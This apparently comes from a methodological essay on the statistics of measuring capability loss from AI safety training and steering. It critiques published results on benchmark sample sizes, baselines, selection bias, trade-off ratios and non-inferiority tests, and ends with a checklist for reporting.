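| Test | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 46.7 → 50.0 | 46.3 → 42.6 | 50.0 → 46.7 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 → 83.6 | 86.2 → 86.6 | 92.0 → 91.1 | 89.8 → 90.2 |
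| GPQA Diamond | – | 46.0 → 39.4 | 49.2 → 48.5 | 42.2 → 46.1 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 → 63.4 | 73.8 → 73.8 | – | 39.6 → 61.6 |

(Chen and colleagues used HumanEval Plus, a stricter version of the test.)

The starting scores on MATH500 differ by almost nine points, although all four groups downloaded the same model. This is probably partly because the two groups with lower scores always took the most likely next word, while the other two sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The *changes* on MATH500 are all within one point of zero. Chen and colleagues tested the trained model that Jiang and colleagues had released, so these two groups measured the same two sets of weights. Their scores were more than six points apart, but the gap was nearly the same before and after training, so their estimates of the change were +0.2 and +0.4.

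On the shorter tests, the changes scatter around zero or slightly below it. Sampling error alone could explain the spread in the GPQA changes of −6.6, −0.8 and +3.9 points, because an unpaired difference on 198 questions with one answer per question has a standard error of five points.

The coding results do not look like noise. Jiang and colleagues found that SafeChain training raised HumanEval accuracy by 24 points, or 40 of the 164 problems, and Chen and colleagues found a similar jump. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the model to program. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests, written without any reasoning, and HumanEval accuracy rose just as much, to 62.2%. Wang and colleagues saw no gain, but in their set-up the model scored 73.8% before safety training. The likeliest explanation is that the other two set-ups marked much of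 the original model's working code as wrong, and that almost any fine-tuning changed the form of its answers enough to fix this. Chen and colleagues mention the jump but say they did not investigate it.

This matters for the claim that SafeChain preserves performance. In Jiang and colleagues' results, one model's 4.6-point average gain comes from coding. On their three mathematics tests, that model lost 2.7 ± 8.3 points, which is consistent with both no loss and the 7.1-point loss that Huang and colleagues found on their own tests. The 8B model's average gain comes mostly from AIME, where its score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues measured the untrained 8B model at 33.3% on AIME, and Chen and colleagues at 40.0%, so the 16.7% starting score was probably too low.

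Jia and colleagues' estimates have much less run-to-run error than the others. With 64 attempts per problem, random variation in the answers adds only about one point to the error of a difference in AIME scores. In their tests, SafeChain training lowered AIME 2024 scores by 3.7 points for DeepSeek's 7B model and 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B. The models almost certainly got worse at those 30 problems. It is less clear whether they got equally worse at competition mathematics in general, because 30 problems is a small sample.

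Their procedure may also understate how much training on SafeChain hurts reasoning. They trained for only one pass because they had seen that longer training hurt reasoning. A developer who chooses the training length based on the damage it does will report less damage than one who follows the original recipe.

For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1 points across five models. The unpaired interval is ±2.5 points, and most of that uncertainty again comes from AIME. Their MMLU-Pro results are far more informative, because the average gain across the five models was 0.2 points with an interval of only ±0.5, assuming the models' errors are independent.

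That is far from the 17 points that Xie and colleagues found with the same dataset. Their MMLU-Pro score is unreliable, but removing it changes little, because scores on the other three tests also fell by 17 points on average. The GSM8K score alone fell by 14.7 points, more than eight standard errors. Xie and colleagues' experiment differed from Wang and colleagues' in at least three ways. It started from s1.1-7B instead of a DeepSeek model, used five times the learning rate, and imposed the 5,000-token limit. All three changed together, so nobody can tell from the published scores how much each one contributed.

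### Which costs survive

The accuracy loss from DirectRefusal is the best established. It appeared in three 32-billion-parameter models, in a second group's copy of one of them, and in s1.1-7B. Two measurements of s1.1-32B put the loss on GPQA at 23 and 25 points. Estimates for MATH500 are further apart, at 18 and 43 points, and it is unclear how much of that loss comes from worse reasoning rather than from answers the grader failed to read.

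The loss seems to come from the form of the DirectRefusal examples, not from learning to refuse. When s1.1-7B was trained on its own rewrites of the same refusals, it scored 65.6% on MATH500, compared with 10.2% after training on the originals, and its rate of safe responses to harmful requests was 96.3% rather than 99.5%. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher math score to the more familiar wording. The rewrites may also have replaced the fixed one-line thought with a longer one, which would make the model less likely to learn to skip its reasoning. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but testing longer thoughts written by another model would.

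There is also good evidence that R2D, a method that trains models to reason about safety as they answer, moderately lowers benchmark scores. Jia and colleagues found that it lowered the MATH500 score of DeepSeek's 7B model by 5.2 points, and Chen and colleagues found a drop of 5.4. Both drops are more than two standard errors from zero, even without pairing. The model also scored lower on AIME and GPQA in both papers. Jia and colleagues measured a 4.7-point drop on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B as well. The two groups' MATH500 estimates for the DeepSeek model nearly match despite different code and different starting scores, whereas the SafeChain estimates disagree.

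SafeChain lowers scores in some models, but in most the loss is small. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that training on the full dataset lowered the score of DeepSeek's 1.5B model by 2.4 ± 1.2 points and that of the 7B model by 0.6 ± 1.3. The Qwen3-8B losses are probably real too. Huang and colleagues' estimate of a 7.1-point loss for s1.1-32B may be roughly right for training on 1,000 harmful examples at a high learning rate, but it is too imprecise to quote without its interval, and it is weak evidence about SafeChain as its developers used it.

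The evidence rules out a large general loss from STAR-1 in the DeepSeek models under its developers' recipe, and Jia and colleagues found no average loss in Qwen3-8B. The 17-point loss in s1.1-7B is real, but it was measured under one particular recipe and token limit. Retraining that model at the lower learning rate and testing both versions with a 32,000-token limit would show whether the dataset caused any of the loss.

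## What false capability changes do to safety-utility conclusions

Suppose a developer drops any safety intervention that appears to lower accuracy by three points or more on a 100-question test. Wang's rule gives the measured change a standard error of 4.7 points at 66% accuracy. The developer will therefore drop an intervention that has no effect on accuracy about a quarter of the time, and keep one that truly lowers it by five points about a third of the time. Running all 1,319 GSM8K questions reduces those error rates to 1% and 6%.

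A longer test makes a wrong conclusion more likely when the error is systematic. If refusal training doesn't reduce ability but parser failures lower the score by four points, the developer drops the method 58% of the time with 100 questions, 78% with GSM8K and 99% with all of MMLU.

### "No significant loss"

With 100 questions, a true five-point loss produces a statistically significant result only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the developer can truthfully report no significant loss.

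Missed losses also add up. Suppose a developer makes five successive changes that each lower a model's score by two points, and tests each version against the previous one on 100 new questions. There is a 73% chance that none of the five tests shows a significant loss, although the final model is ten points worse than the original.

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. One of their safety interventions was a prompt describing common attacks. To check whether the prompt made the agents less useful, they gave four models 56 harmless tasks with and without it. The intervals below use the formula for independent runs.

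| Model | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 12 | −8.9 ± 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 | 29 | −5.4 ± 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 25 | 0.0 ± 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 36 | +3.6 ± 17.9 |

The largest loss is five tasks, and the only gain is two. The strongest evidence the small Llama model's totals allow is five tasks lost and none gained, and even that would not be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

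Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt's effect is "model-dependent", with moderate losses in some models and no uniform reduction. The data don't support that conclusion, because the four changes have a standard deviation of 5.6 points and chance alone would typically produce about six. Pooling the models gives a loss of 2.7 ± 8.9 points, which is compatible with both no loss and a severe one. Chen and colleagues also tested 20 tasks from another benchmark, where scores changed by between −0.028 and +0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they give no intervals for those changes either.

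In a larger study, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to steer four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They report that this did not harm general abilities, except that one method lowered a Qwen model's scores by 29 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. Each evaluation used 500 questions, and they averaged the results over three runs. The smallest loss that a test of this size can reliably detect is about four to six points, depending on how much the averaging reduces noise.

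One method lowered Llama-8B's MMLU score from 55% to 47% and Llama-3B's from 49% to 41%, changes the paper calls insignificant. On 500 questions, an eight-point drop is 2.5 standard errors even without pairing the results by question, so it should normally count as significant. A test that used only the three run averages as its data could easily miss it. These results support the claim that most methods lower MMLU scores only slightly, which is weaker than the paper's claim.

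### "Safety training improves capability"

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful web text to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals, and varied when models began to see this material during their initial training. Models that saw it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for those that first saw it after 20% of training and 35.6% for those that first saw it after 60%. A model trained only on safe text averaged 36.1%. The researchers suggest that earlier interventions "seem to lead to higher levels of capabilities".

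With the usual sizes of those seven test sets, the gain from starting at once, compared with safe text alone, is 1.1 ± 1.4 points. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accounts for 84% of that gain, and the average gain on the other six benchmarks is 0.2 ± 1.6 points. The TriviaQA score rose from 6.0% to 12.7%, which is far too large a change to be sampling error on about 18,000 questions. But TriviaQA requires a short written answer that matches the key, so a model that has read many synthetic conversations may score higher simply because it answers in the expected form more often. Reading the outputs would show whether it does.

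Two of those six benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, could hardly have shown a loss because all four models scored so low on them. The models scored between 19.7% and 22.9% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options gives 20% on average, and none scored above 7.4% on GSM8K.

The claim that the interventions did no serious harm is better supported than the claim of a gain, but it applies only to these particular models. Sam and colleagues report one set of scores per starting time, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

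### Low baselines

A mitigation is a method meant to limit how much capability a model loses in safety training. Researchers usually measure its benefit against a model that had ordinary safety training, so anything that lowers that model's score makes the mitigation look better.

Suppose a model scores 80% before safety training, 75% after ordinary training, and 77% after training with the mitigation. The mitigation recovers two of the five lost points. If ordinary training also changes the form of the answers, and the parser misses 15% of the correct ones, that model's measured score falls from 75% to 64%. The mitigation then appears to recover 13 of 16 lost points. The same error could affect results such as Xie and colleagues' on MATH500, where the refusal-trained baseline scored 10.2%.

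Luck can lower a baseline too. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a repair will choose a model that safety training seems to have damaged badly. Part of the apparent damage is probably bad luck, which a fresh run would not repeat. If the researcher reuses the old baseline score, a repair that does nothing will still appear to help.

A starting score below chance level is a useful warning that later gains may not all be gains in capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks. Before training, Llama-1B scored 19.3% on a science test that mostly has four options and 42.1% on a yes/no reading test, both worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 68.6% and 87.3%. Some of that gain must come from learning to give answers that the scoring program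 could read, and the researchers warn that differences in format may have lowered some scores.

A baseline of zero hides any loss. Goyal and Daumé measured Gemma-2B at 0% on GSM8K with and without steering because it didn't follow the required format, so its five reported changes of 0.00 contain no information about its mathematical ability. They also report that more lenient marking gave comparable scores, which is more useful evidence. Their Qwen-7B baseline of 19% looks wrong too, since the same model scored 60% in Xie and colleagues' tests.

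### Choosing among several interventions

Suppose ten interventions have no effect on capability, and each is tested on 100 questions with a standard error of 4.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average show a gain of about 7 points, and the worst a loss of about 7, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten changes will be statistically significant at the 5% level. A paper that describes only the best intervention will report that a safety method improves capability when it has no effect.

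The errors are not usually independent, because all ten comparisons share one run of the original model. Under Wang's rule, luck in that run contributes half the variance of each change. The typical best and worst changes then narrow to about +5 and −5, but the whole group typically shifts up or down by 3.3 points. If the original model scored three points too low, the changes would run from about −2 to +8, and safety interventions in general would seem to improve capability.

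In Goyal and Daumé's GSM8K results, all five steering methods raised the scores of both Llama models and lowered the score of the Qwen model. The methods may have caused these changes, but the same pattern would appear if the baseline scores happened to be too low for the Llamas and too high for Qwen. Running the original models several more times would help distinguish these explanations.

Picking the best-scoring intervention still misleads when the interventions' true effects differ. If those effects have a standard deviation of two points, the best-scoring of ten would measure about eight points above the group's average, but its true effect would be only about one point above it. Retesting the chosen intervention on new questions removes this bias, because those questions weren't used to choose it.

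Choosing which saved versions of a model to report can bias a comparison in the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared LoRA, a compute-efficient way to fine-tune a model, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the result to preserve safe behaviour. They trained with four combinations of settings for five passes each, giving 20 saved versions to choose from. For LoRA they reported the most accurate version, and for SafeLoRA they reported both the most accurate and the least harmful.

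With Llama-8B, the least harmful SafeLoRA version gave fewer harmful responses than LoRA on all four tasks, but the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave fewer on two tasks and more on the other two. The comparison with the most accurate version is fairer because it selects both models by accuracy. The least harmful SafeLoRA version would need to be compared with the least harmful LoRA version.

### Charts and ratios

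Researchers often plot interventions with safety on one axis and utility on the other, then draw a frontier through the points that no other intervention beats on both. If ten interventions have the same true safety and utility, and the errors on the two axes are independent, about three of them will land on the frontier by chance.

Those three will also seem to show a trade-off. Moving along any such frontier towards more safety always means less utility, because if a point were better on both, its neighbour would not be on the frontier. A downward-sloping frontier is therefore no evidence that improving safety reduces utility. Error bars on both axes for every point make this much easier to see.

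The ratio of safety gained to utility lost is especially unreliable when the true utility loss is small compared with the measurement error. Suppose an intervention makes a model safer by 20 points and truly lowers its utility by two, for a ratio of 10. On a 100-question utility test, a measured loss of one question gives a ratio of 20, no change leaves the ratio undefined, and a gain of one question gives −20. With a standard error of 4.7 points, the test would show a gain about a third of the time, making the ratio negative. A model that became 20 points less safe and lost one point of utility would also have a ratio of −20, so the same ratio can describe an intervention that improves both safety and utility or one that worsens both.

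Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, use a related ratio to compare five steering methods. They divide the improvement in the target behaviour by a measure of side effects:

side effects = √(average of squared changes on all the other tests)

This denominator can't be negative, so a negative ratio means steering moved the target behaviour the wrong way. The paper instead describes negative ratios as cases where side effects outweigh the improvement, and advises against using those combinations. One of these combinations has a ratio of −0.05, which is too close to zero for its sign to mean much. For one method aimed at reducing bias, the ratio was −2.67, 0.53 and 6.76 on three sizes of Qwen model. The method may work better on larger models, but readers can't tell without uncertainty intervals for the ratios.

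Because the measure squares each change, it also counts random noise as a side effect. If steering flipped 10% of verdicts at random without changing the average, it would add about 3.0 points to this measure on a 110-prompt test and 1.5 on a 475-prompt test. Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours such as flattery were among the most affected and reasoning the least. They tested each social behaviour on about 110 prompts and reasoning on sets of 448 and 500, so part of that contrast may come from test size. The effects above ten points in their Llama model are too large to be explained by test size. Their paired tests of individual changes, which they corrected for the number of comparisons, are better evidence than the ratios.

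A developer who needs one number can subtract a weighted utility loss from the safety gain instead of dividing the gain by the loss. If they would give up two points of safety to keep one point of utility, the weight is two. The standard error of this score is easy to calculate, and the score doesn't become huge when the loss is near zero, as the ratio can. The weight is a value judgement, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

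### The safety score has errors too

Safety tests are often as small as utility tests, and strong models give few harmful answers, so a handful of responses can decide the result. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of 3%. Showing that an intervention halves a 5% rate takes about 900 prompts, assuming independent runs and 80% power.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 prompts in total, but each of the four sets had only 200 to 700. They found that the choice of set can reverse the conclusion about whether a model became safer. After they fine-tuned Llama-8B on GSM8K, it gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench (440 prompts) but more often on BeaverTails-Intent (500 prompts). Some of this could be chance. When the rate of harmful responses is near 5%, an unpaired change on 500 prompts has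 an interval of about ±2.7 points. But the sets also contain different requests, and a model can become safer on one kind and less safe on another.

Conclusions also depend on which model judges the responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one model to decide whether responses were harmful and another to decide whether they complied with the request. For a small Llama model, further fine-tuning often lowered the share of responses judged harmful while raising the share judged compliant.

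After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter. The harm judge called many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm. The model's measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% after. In the steering studies, incoherent text was more likely to be mistaken for safe behavior. In both cases, a change in the form of a model's outputs can change its measured safety and utility at the same time.

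Reusing the same prompts makes a safety test look larger than it is. Goyal and Daumé tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, on 2,500 inputs. The inputs combine 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, so they are far from independent. Steering lowered Llama-8B's safety score on this test by 19 to 30 points, depending on the method. Even if each jailbreak counted as a single observation, the largest drops would be nearly three standard errors. Scores dropped for all 20 combinations of method and model, so their main finding, that steering against overrefusal weakens resistance to jailbreaks, looks reliable.

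### Testing whether a loss is small enough

The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that nothing changed, so readers can mistake a small test's failure to detect a loss for evidence that there was none. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the loss is too big, and the developer has to show that it isn't.

The method comes from medicine. Doctors may want a new drug because it has fewer side effects than the existing one, and they will accept it if it works nearly as well. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes the aim as showing that the new treatment's efficacy is not below a margin fixed in advance. A safety intervention fits this pattern well, since its advantage is safety and its utility only has to be close to the original model's.

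With a limit L, the two hypotheses are

assumed at the start: true loss ≥ L

to be shown: true loss < L

The intervention passes at the 5% level if

measured loss + 1.64 × standard error of the change < L

If the loss limit is two points, the model's accuracy is 66%, and the paired variance is p(1 − p), passing the test with a measured loss of exactly zero takes 1.64² × 0.2244/0.02², or about 1,500 questions. That is a minimum, because a harmless intervention will show some loss half the time. For an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is zero, the 1.64 becomes 1.64 + 0.84, and the number rises to about 3,500.

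| Limit | To pass with a measured loss of zero | 80% chance of passing, true loss zero | 80% chance of passing, true loss half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,070 | 13,900 | 55,500 |
| 2 points | 1,520 | 3,470 | 13,900 |
| 3 points | 670 | 1,540 | 6,170 |
| 5 points | 240 | 555 | 2,220 |

The required number of questions falls when fewer verdicts change. Singh's median for compressed models on GSM8K is 7.7% of verdicts changed. At that rate, a two-point limit requires about 1,200 questions, so the full benchmark is just long enough.

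An equivalence test runs one such test in each direction, so it sets a limit on gains as well as losses. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) uses this design to compare a language model with human experts, partly on the grounds that equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials that look for a difference. They need smaller samples only when the limit is wide. For a two-point limit, an equivalence test needs about 4,800 questions, more than the 4,400 needed to detect a two-point loss.

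A capability loss can be statistically significant and still within the accepted limit, because it can be both real and smaller than that limit. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, found significant differences for four models, the largest 4.8 points, all well inside its limit of ten. The benchmark's designers chose that limit to match their own tolerance for differences in puzzle difficulty, but it would be far too loose for judging how much capability a safety intervention removes.

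Unlike an ordinary significance test, this test becomes easier to pass when the benchmark is bad. Gemma scored 0% on GSM8K before and after steering, a result that has a standard error of zero and would satisfy any limit. The developer therefore needs to show that the test can detect damage, for example by running it on a deliberately damaged model, as Bhandari and Wade in effect did with MMLU.

### Who sets the limit, and when

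No formula gives the right limit. The 2017 trials paper says the limit rests on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement, and the same goes for models. A two-point loss may be trivial in a chatbot but unacceptable in software that checks prescriptions. A large safety gain can also justify a larger loss.

The developer knows the product best but has an interest in a generous limit. The people who will rely on the model, or a regulator acting for them where mistakes could hurt the public, have a better claim to set it. In research papers, the researchers will usually have to choose the limit themselves, and they should justify it and write it down before they see the scores. The limit should also apply to the total loss from a fixed original model. Otherwise, five interventions could each pass a two-point limit and together lower the score by nearly ten points.

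*PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use tools, shows how to handle a limit for negligible change that is chosen after the main results are in. A reviewer suggested seven points, and the intervals for all five comparisons fell within that limit, even when widened to account for the number of comparisons. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and states that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible.

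Authors can also avoid choosing a limit by reporting the tightest one their data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. Readers can then compare it with whatever limit they care about. For capability lost to a safety intervention, the tightest limit is the measured loss plus 1.64 standard errors. The table gives this limit for some of the published results, using the formula for independent runs.

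| Result | Measured change | Largest loss the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, 56 tasks (Chen and colleagues) | −8.9 | 22.5 points |
| Safety prompt, Qwen3-32B, 56 tasks (Chen and colleagues) | +3.6 | 11.5 points |
| Mildest loss in Llama-8B on MMLU, 500 questions (Goyal and Daumé) | −1 | 6.2 points |
| Pretraining from the start, six benchmarks without TriviaQA (Sam and colleagues) | +0.2 | 1.1 points |

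All four results come from papers that report little or no general harm. Only the last would pass a two-point limit.

### Whether early research can afford this

Researchers often try hundreds of settings, and they can fairly object that testing each one on thousands of questions would stop the work. At 4,000 tokens per answer and $5 per million tokens, running 3,500 questions on one version of a model costs about $70. Testing all 224 steered versions in a study like Raj's would cost nearly $16,000.

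But only the versions that a paper makes claims about need the full test. A researcher can screen all 224 versions on a small subset, pick one or two, and test those and the original on new questions for a few hundred dollars. The screening will sometimes discard a good setting, but that is tolerable when many of the settings are similar.

The objection is weak for some studies because testing takes much less compute than the intervention. Sam and colleagues trained each model on 32 high-end GPUs for six or seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, and ran their evaluations on one smaller GPU. Few academic groups, however, could pay to repeat the training with several seeds.

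Better record-keeping can sometimes strengthen a comparison without more runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims equivalence within five points from three runs, although results were available for 5,000 individual problems. The results for each problem were not linked across conditions, so a paired test was not possible, and the paper calls its claim suggestive. Saving a problem number with each score would have allowed that test.

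Large evaluation sets are hardest to get for agent tasks, because someone has to build each task and each can take dozens of steps to run. A group with only 56 tasks should still publish its results with the interval, but it should not claim that the intervention preserved utility.

### A reporting list

A reader can check any claimed safety cost, or claimed lack of one, against these points:

1. How many questions did the researchers use, how did they choose them, and did both versions of the model answer the same ones?
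2. What is the signed change, with a 95% interval, and how many questions did the model lose and gain?
3. Did they measure the original model in the same set-up, and is its score above chance and close to what other groups found?
4. How many outputs were unreadable, refused or cut off, before and after?
5. What were the temperature and token limit, and how many answers did the model give to each question?
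6. If the claim is about a method, how many separately trained models or steering vectors does it rest on, and did a placebo control show the same loss?
7. How many interventions, settings and saved versions did they try, and did the final scores come from new questions?
8. If they report no loss, what limit did they use, who chose it and when? If they used none, how large a loss do the data leave open?
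9. How many prompts, which benchmarks and which judge produced the safety score, and does a second benchmark agree?
10. Can other people get the outputs and the marks for each question?
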